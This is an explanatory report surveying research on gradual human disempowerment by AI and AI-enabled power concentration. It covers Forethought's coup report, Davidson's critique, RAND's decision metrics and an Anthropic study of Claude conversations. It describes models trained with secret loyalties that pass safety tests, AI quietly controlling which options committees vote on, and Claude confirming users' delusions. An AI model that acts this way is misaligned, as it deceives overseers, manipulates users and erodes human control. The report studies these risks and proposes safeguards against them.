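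He also asks for better versions of the objections to the paper. Some critics argued that humanity will have every incentive to solve these problems anyway, and others that economic growth will outpace the decline in people's share. Some readers thought competition was the whole problem. Douglas disagrees, because a technology can lead people to harm themselves even when no rival gains from it, as certain drugs do. A world government strong enough to end competition between countries would still contain officials who flattered their superiors and politicians who bought votes.

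### Duvenaud on democracy

Duvenaud, a computer scientist, used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested whether AI models were aligned. He argues that democracy could be in danger even if that work succeeds. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that democracies spread because countries that educated and empowered their citizens had stronger armies and economies. That advantage disappears if AI can do the fighting and producing.

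The 2025 paper explains why a state might stop caring about citizens it doesn't need. Duvenaud adds a reason for the state to fear them. Governments can tolerate roadblocks and civil disobedience today partly because most people have jobs to go to. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing but free time, a state that allowed protest as effective as today's would collapse. Governments would therefore restrict protest, and they would have less reason not to if the economy no longer needed people to move around freely.

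Wiblin pointed out the tension in people losing their political power because they had become such good activists, and Duvenaud accepted that description. His prediction requires governments to suppress the protests before the protesters win lasting protections, which is plausible if AI systems run the police but far from certain.

He also expects people to become less tolerant of each other. Someone who starts a successful business today usually takes nothing from the neighbours. If everyone lived on a basic income from a fixed budget, more money for one group would mean less for another. Religious communities with many children might ask for larger payments, for example, and childless people would have a reason to object. The government would have to decide which ways of life deserved support. Duvenaud concedes that everyone could campaign together for a bigger budget, so people's interests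 would not conflict completely.

Elections might change little. A candidate could promise to protect human jobs and then find no workable way to slow automation without the country falling behind others. Politicians would also come to rely on AI advisers, which Duvenaud thinks could make them better representatives at first. He worries less that one party will seize power permanently than that competition will push every party towards the same policies.

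Wiblin asked why ownership would not protect people, since the profits of AI would flow to its human owners. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also imagined a family living in luxury on an acre of land while the machine economy grows around it. Eventually land or energy becomes scarce, and the family's acre could support millions of digital minds instead. The government or others in the economy might begin to see the family as selfish.

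Duvenaud admits that this is one of the less certain parts of his argument, and that people might go on collecting a small rent forever. The aristocrats are also an imperfect example. By his account they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, and they lost their position to other people. Their history is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they will lose their homes.

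Duvenaud puts the probability that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, a figure that covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people slowly lose some of their influence, and then either alignment fails or a faster takeover follows. He considers ordinary research on loss of control badly underfunded, and research on how to align civilisation even more so, although he finds it much harder to make progress on the latter. One attempt is the series of workshops he helps run on society after AGI, which explore which good futures could last, a question that also interests Douglas.

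### Who else has taken up the idea?

By 2026 the idea had spread well beyond the original group. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, a CBS News article, reported that gradual disempowerment was the top concern of Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that measures the abilities of AI-driven robots. In the same article, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, recommended "strategic friction", deliberately keeping people involved at certain steps so that they stay alert and keep their skills.

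Academic papers have applied the idea of gradual disempowerment on very different scales. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers armed forces that give up human control bit by bit. It recommends tracking changes over long periods, but concludes that the concept still needs a formal definition, even for military systems alone.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) is about one person and one AI adviser. A user might check every answer in the first week and hardly any after a year. A safety test before launch could show that no single answer would do much harm, but later answers would become more dangerous as the user's trust grew. Coefficient Giving and Canada's research council NSERC supported the work.

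*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and his co-authors, and objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### A model of short-sighted government

In March 2026 Subramanyam Sahoo, a researcher outside the original group, tried to turn part of the argument into mathematics. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) studies the tendency of governments to respond to visible crises while neglecting slower dangers. Sahoo, the sole author, was a fellow of MARS, a mentorship programme for alignment researchers, at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. The paper also lists the University of Cambridge as an affiliation.

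Sahoo argues that AI systems competing for attention promote whatever causes the most outrage, and that officials respond by moving money and staff from prevention to emergencies. In this account, officials also let AI make more of the decisions because people seem too slow. Experts on long-term problems leave or fall out of practice. The government then has fewer people who could challenge the AI's recommendations, so it delegates even more.

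The central equation tracks *C*, an institution's capacity to question and change what AI systems recommend:

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − 0.08 × *D* − 0.09 × *U*)

*D* is the share of decisions the institution delegates to AI, from 0 to 1. *U* is 1 if its own capacity goes unused that year and 0 if it is used. Suppose a finance ministry starts with a capacity of 100 and delegates half its decisions. If its economists never use their skills, capacity falls by 13% a year and reaches about 25 after ten years. If they keep practising, capacity falls by 4% a year and is still about 66 after ten years. In a second relationship, *D* rises as public outrage grows and as capacity falls.

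With these values, Sahoo finds that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as a public register for challenging AI decisions, delay it by several years but do not prevent it. Sahoo therefore proposes larger changes, including prevention budgets that politicians could not divert during a crisis and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions. These changes would keep officials capable of governing but make government slower and less efficient.

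The model shows how such a decline could reinforce itself, but it is weak evidence that the decline will happen. The number in brackets is never above 1, so capacity can never grow, and in the model even a ministry that trained new economists could not recover. Sahoo tested slower and faster rates of loss, which moved the point of no return to between 8 and 50 years, and considered the result robust because the outcome was the same each time. But every version assumed that delegation destroys capacity and that nothing rebuilds it.

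The data have problems too. Sahoo supports the rate of loss from disuse partly with an article called "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", whose title suggests the opposite. A case study reports that inflation-adjusted US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo equates these sums with about 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which is impossible because the government spends trillions of dollars a year. The percentages may be shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. Even with correct figures, a budget trend that began long before AGI could show only that prevention loses funding after a crisis.

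Sahoo acknowledges that the model cannot represent sudden political change, that one country's budget is too little evidence and that the rates are uncertain. The model also treats outrage as coming from outside, although politicians and companies often create it on purpose. The paper's proposed indicators may prove more useful than its forecast. They include how long experts stay in prevention jobs compared with emergency jobs, and how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations. Researchers could start measuring both in governments that already use AI, without accepting the rest of the model.

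## Which groups study AI-enabled concentration of power?

Forethought, a research non-profit, studies how a few people could use AI to seize control of a country. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), describes how most people could lose power to a rich minority without a coup. Like the 2025 paper, both Forethought and *The Intelligence Curse* start from the fact that powerful people currently need others to work for them, but they put more weight than the paper does on outcomes in which a small group keeps control.

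### How a few people could end up in control

If AI systems reliably follow instructions, it matters a lot who gives them. Large projects have always needed many workers who found the work at least tolerable. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A group that could do the same work with AI would not have to persuade people to do it.

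Whoever had the best systems would gain the most. If AI took over AI research, the leading company's systems could help build better ones, and a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. Hadshar considers the extreme case, in which one company or country becomes richer than the rest of the world combined. Suppose a company produces a tenth of the world's output and grows by 50% a year, while everyone else grows by 5%. It would produce more than half of world output after a little over six years and 99% after about 19. This assumes that no rival catches up and no government breaks up the company. Hadshar calls such routes to power speculative.

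She also tells a fictional story about politics, in which a company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, but the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger get persuasive arguments for it. By 2035 the two companies' executives could seize control of the council, but they have no need to because they already get the decisions they want.

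In this story, the council's AI systems secretly favour Apex, but nobody stages a coup. The bias is hard to resist partly because the government depends on taxes from AI companies and citizens now do little work that they could withhold. Hadshar expects that deliberate power grabs, economic forces and the erosion of people's ability to understand events will reinforce each other. The experts she spoke to disagree about which matters most.

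### Forethought's report on coups

Forethought launched in 2025 to study how the world should prepare for AI systems more capable than people. Its founders include the philosopher William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. It has legal and administrative ties to the older Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, whose fellowships and other activities have ended. AXRP's podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (August 2025) describes Davidson as a senior research fellow who previously focused on how fast AI might improve and had more recently turned to coups.

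Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, partly because plotters need many people to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three developments that could remove that need.

The simplest is open loyalty. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even against the law. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation. The danger would become obvious only when the leader gave an illegal order and nobody was left to refuse it.

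AI systems could also have secret loyalties. An executive at an AI company might train a model to serve the executive's interests while behaving normally in tests. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the armed forces might eventually buy weapons whose AI had the same loyalty. Inspectors would struggle to detect the loyalty if the company's AI was much more capable than theirs.

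Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design, persuasion or strategy. They could disable an army's automated weapons without fighting them. They might not need a large force, because a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

The authors say developers should write and enforce rules against helping with a coup, which would apply even to their chief executives. Developers should also audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent parties. They also say governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading AI projects and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. If three companies supplied an army's drones, for example, a secret loyalty in one company's software would give a plotter control of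 only that company's drones.

Many of these safeguards are weak because they depend on the people they are meant to restrain. A president who can appoint the auditors can also replace them, and Hadshar warns that leaders may remove protections that become inconvenient. Safeguards are likely to work best if legislatures and companies adopt them early, before anyone knows who would gain from removing them.

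The authors consider AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. They also see the two threats as similar, because an automated army could obey a disloyal general or pursue its own goals. Auditing a model for hidden goals could help with both.

### Does everyone lose power, or only most people?

Forethought's researchers disagree about how gradual disempowerment relates to concentration of power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) published rough notes from a couple of days spent on the 2025 gradual disempowerment paper. He found its argument most convincing for scenarios where AI systems are misaligned or some people stay in power. He guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

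Davidson's economic objection starts from a point Wiblin put to Duvenaud, that the income from AI would go to its human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition could keep them from saving much. If an AI worker earned $10 an hour and cost $6 an hour to run, companies would add copies until the wage fell close to $6, and governments could tax whatever remained. Davidson accepts that this would concentrate wealth among a small fraction of people, but argues that those people would still control it.

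He makes a similar argument about culture. AI might produce most media, but people would still choose what to watch and read. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

Davidson's argument about the state seems the strongest. He expects a few dozen people to control the leading governments and AI companies. Aligned AI systems could honestly warn these people that they were about to lose everything, and the group would be small enough to negotiate. Its members would also deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement would risk losing the benefits of later ones. He couldn't see how competition would force the presidents of the United States and China to give up all their power under those conditions.

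Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might serve their interests better than they do. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, so researchers could postpone much of the work until they have better evidence and better AI to help them.

Davidson then tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 AI companies compete across several rival blocs, using AI systems that have preferences but don't seek power. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use these systems, even though more than 99% of what they produce goes to purposes that people would consider worthless. People adopt ideologies that justify the arrangement, including the belief that AI should replace humanity. Companies stop offering AI that tells the truth about awkward subjects because it makes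 them look bad. Governments cannot agree to stop because each would have to let a rival's AI inspect its systems and fears that the AI would steal secrets. Davidson found this scenario more coherent than he had expected but still thought it unlikely.

### The replies to Davidson

Kulveit answered that he and Davidson meant different things by alignment. He thinks people could lose control gradually even if AI did what its developers wanted and handled conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. If "aligned" meant that AI did what humanity would want on reflection, he would agree with Davidson. Davidson replied that even under the weaker definition he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

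Kulveit also doubts that formal power protects anyone. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government uses it. Similarly, a president might sign whatever the government's AI systems had prepared. One reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, because Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II. That would make the monarchy a better precedent for takeover than for a gradual loss of control. The same reader acknowledged that writers had persuaded some aristocrats to give up power voluntarily, which is closer to what Kulveit fears from AI-made culture.

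Kulveit argues that what people watch and read partly shapes their preferences, so whoever makes most of the culture shapes the demand for it. He points to anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, that influence some of the richest Americans. Davidson answers that people would own the AI systems that produced culture. But an owner who wants profit may choose whatever keeps an audience's attention, as many producers of clickbait already do.

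Other defenders of the paper disputed that ownership would keep people safe. One noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. This is a good argument that many people would miss out on ownership, but the same rules would stop most AI systems from investing too. Davidson concluded that the argument was a reason to expect power concentration. The defender who raised it also explained that theft becomes more dangerous when wages disappear, because a worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

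One of the paper's co-authors addressed the question of elites, suggesting that a leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Once some leaders made that bargain, others might have to follow to avoid falling behind. Cooperation could also fail because rivals could not agree on how to split the benefits. This could explain why leaders might lose control despite good advice, but it requires nearly all of them to accept a bad bargain or fail to reach a better one.

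The disagreement may matter less to most people than it seems, because they still lose their wages and their influence over the state in the scenario Davidson considers more likely. The scenarios differ in whether someone with human interests remains in charge and could later choose to give power back.

### A doubt about whether people would let it happen

In a comment under Forethought's launch post, a staff member gave three reasons for putting less effort into gradual disempowerment: people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and stop them, especially with help from advanced AI; the more likely scenarios might be strange without being bad; and any that were bad might be very hard to prevent. The staff member did not speak for everyone, and believed that Davidson and his colleague Fin Moorhouse were "pretty worried" about such futures. Forethought has continued to engage with the subject,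 including in *Is gradual disempowerment inevitable?*, a podcast interview with Raymond Douglas.

A commenter who took the thesis more seriously replied that foresight would not be enough, because competition could still push companies to make choices they knew were dangerous. The commenter also thought many AI safety researchers had already been too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competition. If people assume that others will deal with a problem, it can remain neglected even though everyone knows about it.

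Both sides have a point, but about different stages. Foresight helps if someone can turn it into binding rules while voters and workers still have influence. If governments wait until the damage is obvious, they may have less reason to listen to the people harmed.

### The intelligence curse

In December 2024 Laine argued that AI able to replace workers would reduce society's incentives to care about people and make those already in power harder to remove. Drago named the problem in *The Intelligence Curse*, an early essay that he now marks as out of date. The essay argues that AGI, like coal and oil, would need very wealthy organisations to develop it, and that a few of those organisations would control it. Laine and Drago then expanded the argument into the series.

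The name adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of many resource-rich countries to do worse than their economic advantages would suggest. Drago and Laine's argument about governments is similar to the 2025 paper's argument about rentier states, but they extend it to companies. A law firm might stop hiring trainees because AI can do their work, then replace its junior lawyers and finally most of its partners. At each step, the firm would have fewer reasons to train anyone or pay them well. Drago and Laine therefore expect powerful people to neglect everyone else even if they aren't hostile.

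One reader objected that, unlike oil, AGI might have its own goals. The reply was that AGI would create incentives similar to those oil creates, not that it would behave like a resource. The comparison therefore works best while people still control AI and gives little guidance on what happens if they lose control.

Drago and Laine propose averting AI catastrophes with technical defences, so that governments don't have to put AI under central control to keep people safe. For example, better defences against engineered viruses would make it safer to give a small laboratory access to a capable AI model, and its scientists could then compete with a large company instead of depending on it. Drago and Laine also propose widely distributing AI that makes people more productive, and democratising institutions so that citizens keep their influence as AI becomes more powerful.

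Drago and Laine founded Workshop Labs to pursue the second remedy by building personal AI models that learn from their users' data and that the users control. A bookkeeper could train one on years of experience with local businesses and sell its services. If an employer owned the model instead, it might learn the same skills and replace the bookkeeper. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, Drago also discusses what companies and individuals could do to keep people in control.

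Personal models may not preserve anyone's bargaining power for long. They help if a person knows something valuable that other AI systems cannot easily learn. If general models became better at bookkeeping than any bookkeeper's personal model, the personal model would be worth little. No public study appears to show that Workshop Labs' products have raised users' incomes or made them harder to replace.

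### Would AI money work like oil money?

Norway is the obvious difficulty for the comparison, because it found large oil reserves in 1969 and remains one of the world's most secure democracies. The state puts its oil revenue into a public fund and aims to spend only the fund's expected return. Botswana found diamonds soon after independence in 1966 and has held regular elections since. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed throughout. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied many countries over long periods and found no general tendency for dependence on oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian.

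These cases show that resource wealth does not determine how a government treats its citizens. Norway had elections, courts and independent unions long before it had oil, so people could demand a share of the money. This supports Drago and Laine's proposal to strengthen institutions early. It also suggests that AI wealth might do less damage in an established democracy than in a state where a small elite already controls the government.

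But Norway and Botswana, like other resource-rich states, still need their people to work. AI could both provide revenue and replace workers, which no natural resource has done.

The change could also begin well before AI dominated the economy. By 1900 nitrate and iodine accounted for 14% of Chile's GDP but about half of its government's revenue. A government might similarly come to rely on taxes from AI companies while most people still had jobs. Tracking AI's share of tax revenue as well as its share of the economy could give an early warning.

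### Where the remedies conflict

Some proposals help against both power grabs and gradual disempowerment. If companies had to report which AI capabilities they used and how much computing power they gave each one, outsiders could notice either a plot to seize power or a slow transfer of decisions to machines. Hadshar considers such transparency a good candidate for work that helps in several scenarios. She also recommends AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. Voters could use them to expose a propaganda campaign or to understand a law that AI had drafted.

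The ideal number of AI developers is harder to agree on. Hadshar suggests building data centres in several democracies and sharing the best systems widely, so that no single group gains a decisive advantage. But according to the 2025 paper, competition creates much of the pressure to remove people from decisions, and more developers could increase competition. In the Forethought comment, the staff member recognises this problem and writes that concern about gradual disempowerment strengthens the case for a single project, perhaps run by several countries, but is very unsure about that conclusion. Such a project would give its leaders the exclusive access that the coup report warns about.

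AI systems that obey the law instead of a leader raise a similar problem. They would protect a country from a president who ordered them to arrest the opposition, but Kulveit fears that government AI loyal to the state as a whole would leave no human with real power over it, while AI loyal to the president would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. Keeping human soldiers and officials in important posts would reduce both dangers, though it would sacrifice some speed and efficiency. Davidson would accept that loss only until people had strong evidence that the AI was aligned.

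Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but Hadshar notes that it could make a power grab by officials easier. Redistribution has the same weakness, because people who live on state payments depend on whoever controls the state. Davidson suggests that governments tax AI, give everyone some money and require them to invest it and spend only the income. People would not need a new government payment every year, but they would still need the government to protect their property, so a leader who had already seized power could confiscate the investments.

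Researchers also differ on publicity. The commenter who replied to Forethought's staff thinks many people find gradual disempowerment easier to believe than other AI disasters, so discussing it could help build public support for action. Hadshar fears giving ideas to people who want power, and thinks too much attention could encourage them to seize it before someone else does. She prefers work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, to detailed descriptions of how a coup might succeed.

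## Which groups measure whether people are losing influence?

Wages and votes can be counted, but nobody has a standard way to measure how far people still decide what happens in their societies. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss of this influence. Both work at RAND, a US non-profit that does policy research. Their report is one of the few attempts to supply such metrics.

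Counting the decisions people make would not be enough to measure their influence. Suppose a loan officer approves 200 AI recommendations a day and never changes one. The bank's records would show 200 human decisions a day, but the bank would have made the same loans without the officer. A researcher would need to know how often the outcome depended on the officer, which the bank does not record. Decisions also differ in importance. An AI system that plans a thousand delivery routes has less power than one that sets a country's interest rate, so any total would have to weight decisions by importance, and people would disagree about the weights.

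### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and his co-authors proposed several indicators in the 2025 paper. Some have a rough equivalent among figures that governments and researchers already publish.

| Area | Proposed indicator | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and other capital | Labour's share of GDP, in national accounts |
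| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI makes with little oversight | No regular figure known |
| Economy | Money that AI systems spend without supervision | No regular figure known |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates | Occasional estimates |
| Culture | How often and how deeply people deal with AI compared with each other | Time-use surveys, which cover contact between people; studies of chatbot use |
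| State | Complexity of legislation | Page counts of laws and regulations |
| State | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Inventories of AI uses, such as those of US federal agencies |
| State | Whether democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes | Democracy ratings, such as those of the V-Dem Institute |

Most of these figures are poor measures of gradual disempowerment. Labour's share of GDP can fall because companies gain market power or buy ordinary machinery, and it doesn't show who makes a company's decisions. An inventory of government AI might count a chatbot that drafts letters and a system that ranks asylum claims as one entry each, although they affect people's lives very differently. Democracy ratings could stay high while elections changed less and less, because a vote can be free and fair even if the winner has little power.

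The missing economic indicators are harder to produce because companies would have to supply the data. A hospital's accounts record what it pays for scheduling software, but not whether managers revise the software's rotas or use them unchanged. Companies do hold detailed records of how people use chatbots, and one AI company has let researchers analyse its records.

### What Claude users handed over

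In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic, with Douglas and Duvenaud, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

The researchers illustrate the difference with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered species. It might instead describe the forest accurately but pressure the person into ranking economic needs above protecting it. Or the person might understand the forest and want to protect it, but submit an AI-written public comment that misstates their position.

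The researchers could rarely tell from chat transcripts what somebody deeply values, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", a conversation's potential to have one of these effects. A high score indicates risk but doesn't show that harm occurred. A doctor has similar potential over a patient, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but whether the patient loses anything depends on how the doctor behaves.

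A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message. Software then grouped descriptions of similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

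| What the AI could distort | Example of severe potential | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | User trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | User hands over many decisions across different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

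These percentages are small, but the researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About one conversation in 300 also showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute mental health crisis.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with roughly 5% on healthcare and wellness and under 1% on software development. Software development made up around 40% of all use, which kept the overall average low.

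Users had usually asked for the kind of response they received. Claude agreed too readily with users' existing beliefs more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. These beliefs included claims that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In one group of conversations, people asked Claude for complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them, then returned for more. Few users objected. Both potential and actual distortion were more common among users who were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the AI, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

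The ratings are less precise than the percentages make them appear. More than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test. A system that rated everything "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The researchers acknowledge that the classifiers make mistakes and advise against treating the results as exact rates.

### Did it get worse, and did users mind?

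Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that time, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual distortion also increased that summer but fell towards the end of the period.

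The increase began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the releases alone cannot explain it. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. People may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems.

Changes in who leaves ratings could also create a false trend. For example, 50 of 1,000 rated conversations might be worrying, and 500 of the others might be complaints about simple errors. If a better model stops making those errors, the complaints disappear and the worrying share doubles from 5% to 10%, even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

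Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. People who had adopted false beliefs also gave higher ratings than average. Ratings were lower than average only where there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, often because those users expressed regret. Satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect distortion, since the people who most need a warning may be pleased with the service.

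This could affect AI training, because developers decide which behaviour to reward using preference models, which predict which answers people will like. The researchers created 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. It picked disempowering answers about as often as a random choice would have. Training with that model might not make the problem much worse, but would not reliably correct it.

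### From one conversation to a society

The study measures only part of what the 2025 paper describes. A journalist who loses her job to AI and then gets accurate, respectful advice from Claude counts as empowered in that conversation, although she has lost income and influence. The researchers' definition covers how well people understand and respond to their circumstances, and deliberately leaves out whether those circumstances suit them. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment either, and the researchers give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

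They do suggest a connection. Before AI replaces people entirely, people who work with AI will probably outcompete people who work alone. If the AI's judgements gradually replace those of its human partner, important work could drift away from what people value even though a person still signs it. Testing that would require following the same people over time and comparing their work with that of people who don't use AI. The study looked at single consumer conversations and didn't cover the automated systems that companies build.

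Anthropic was also studying its own product. Two of the four authors worked there, Claude models rated Claude's conversations, and outsiders cannot inspect the private transcripts. If Claude overlooks a certain kind of flattery when talking to users, it might also miss it when rating the conversation. The company did publish unwelcome results, and the researchers released their prompts and rating scales so others could repeat the analysis. They expect rates to differ at other companies, whose chatbots behave differently and attract different users.

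### RAND's model of group decisions

At RAND, mathematician Alvin Moon and policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux start from groups rather than individuals. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to look for decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants who get their way if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

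Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They identify three ways AI could change the results.

- **Human disenfranchisement** removes people from decisions. If software takes over the work of two committee members and their seats disappear, two people are enough to decide where it used to take three.
- **AI enfranchisement** gives AI systems a share of the decision. If the committee of five adds two AI members, a majority is four out of seven. There are now 35 minimal coalitions, and only five of them consist entirely of people. Nobody has lost a vote, but the humans need four of their five members to agree if they want to act without AI support.
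- **AI agenda control** leaves the votes alone and changes which options people get to vote on.

These committees are illustrations, but the same counting would work for a real board or council whose rules are known. Markets and cultures are harder to measure this way. Millions of shoppers and shopkeepers affect the price of bread, and no rule specifies which of them would have to agree to change it. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to many kinds of decision-making processes, but a researcher would first have to describe each process as a choice by identifiable participants.

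The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition were one AI system, people could decide nothing without it. But the coalition could also be a human dictator, or all the members of a council that requires unanimity. Its size and membership therefore matter as much as the fact that there is only one, because they distinguish gradual disempowerment from power concentration, and both from an unusually strict voting rule.

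The mathematics shows where power lies in the end state. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the research, Boudreaux gives practical reasons why people might not get that power back. AI systems would have to agree to return control, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated. These obstacles are stronger in some institutions than in others. A library could probably return to choosing its own books within weeks, but people could not so easily take back control of an electricity grid that nobody had run by hand for twenty years.

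The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, says RAND wants to protect humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment. It also reports that all three mechanisms are already visible in daily American life. The model offers a way to recognise and count such changes, but it does not estimate how far they have gone.

### How an AI could decide a unanimous vote

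Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people may never learn about the options that AI leaves out.

A council committee of five has to choose a use for an empty building. Three members prefer a clinic, then a library, then a car park. The other two prefer the library, then the clinic, then the car park. With all three options in front of them, the members choose the clinic by three votes to two.

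Now suppose an AI system prepares the shortlist and leaves out the clinic, perhaps because it gives too much weight to running costs. The committee then chooses the library over the car park by five votes to nil. The minutes record a unanimous human decision, although most members would have preferred something else. The AI can choose the winner by pairing either the clinic or the library with the unpopular car park.

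Any three members could still decide between the two remaining options, so an observer who looked only at the final vote would find nothing wrong. To see the change, the observer must also look at the shortlist. The clinic can win only if the AI lists it and three members vote for it, so every coalition that can choose the clinic must now include the AI.

Officials have always prepared shortlists too, and most committees would be overwhelmed without them. A good AI shortlist might include options that a tired official would have missed. The committee keeps more control if it can see which options the AI rejected and put them back. An auditor could test how much the AI's rejections affect decisions by restoring rejected options in a random sample of cases and counting how often the result changes.

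### Which records would reveal a trend?

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. RAND emphasises trends over time rather than any single decision to delegate.

To measure overrides, an organisation would have to record each AI recommendation alongside the final decision and later find out which was right. The override rate alone can mislead. Suppose an AI system at a benefits office makes 1,000 mistakes in a year and officials correct 800 of them. The following year they override it only 100 times. If the system made just 125 mistakes that year, the officials still caught 80% and were as alert as before. If it made 1,000 again, they caught only 10%. Sahoo's proposed count of how often officials challenge AI has the same weakness. An office could address it by occasionally inserting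 recommendations it knows to be wrong and checking whether anyone notices.

The time officials have to decide is easier to record. Case-management software could log when a recommendation arrived, when the official made the decision and whether they opened the evidence. An official who handles 90 cases in a day of seven and a half hours has five minutes for each. If the target rises to 450 cases, the official has one minute for each and may have no realistic choice but to accept most recommendations. The logs still wouldn't show how much thought the official gave a case, since someone can leave a file open for an hour without considering it.

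Measuring an AI's scope would require a register of the tasks it performs, the money it can spend and the decisions that take effect without anyone's approval. The register would also need to name the underlying model. Otherwise, if ten departments each gave a modest task to a different product and all ten products ran on the same model, no department would see how much authority that model had gained.

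RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as developers already test whether new models can help with cyberattacks. The results would depend on where people used the model, since the same model could answer a doctor's questions and leave the decision to the doctor, or approve and reject insurance claims on its own. So Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to track who belongs to their decisive coalitions over time, and to test whether they could restore human decision-making if needed. For example, a tax office could process one day's returns without AI each year and record how many its staff completed correctly.

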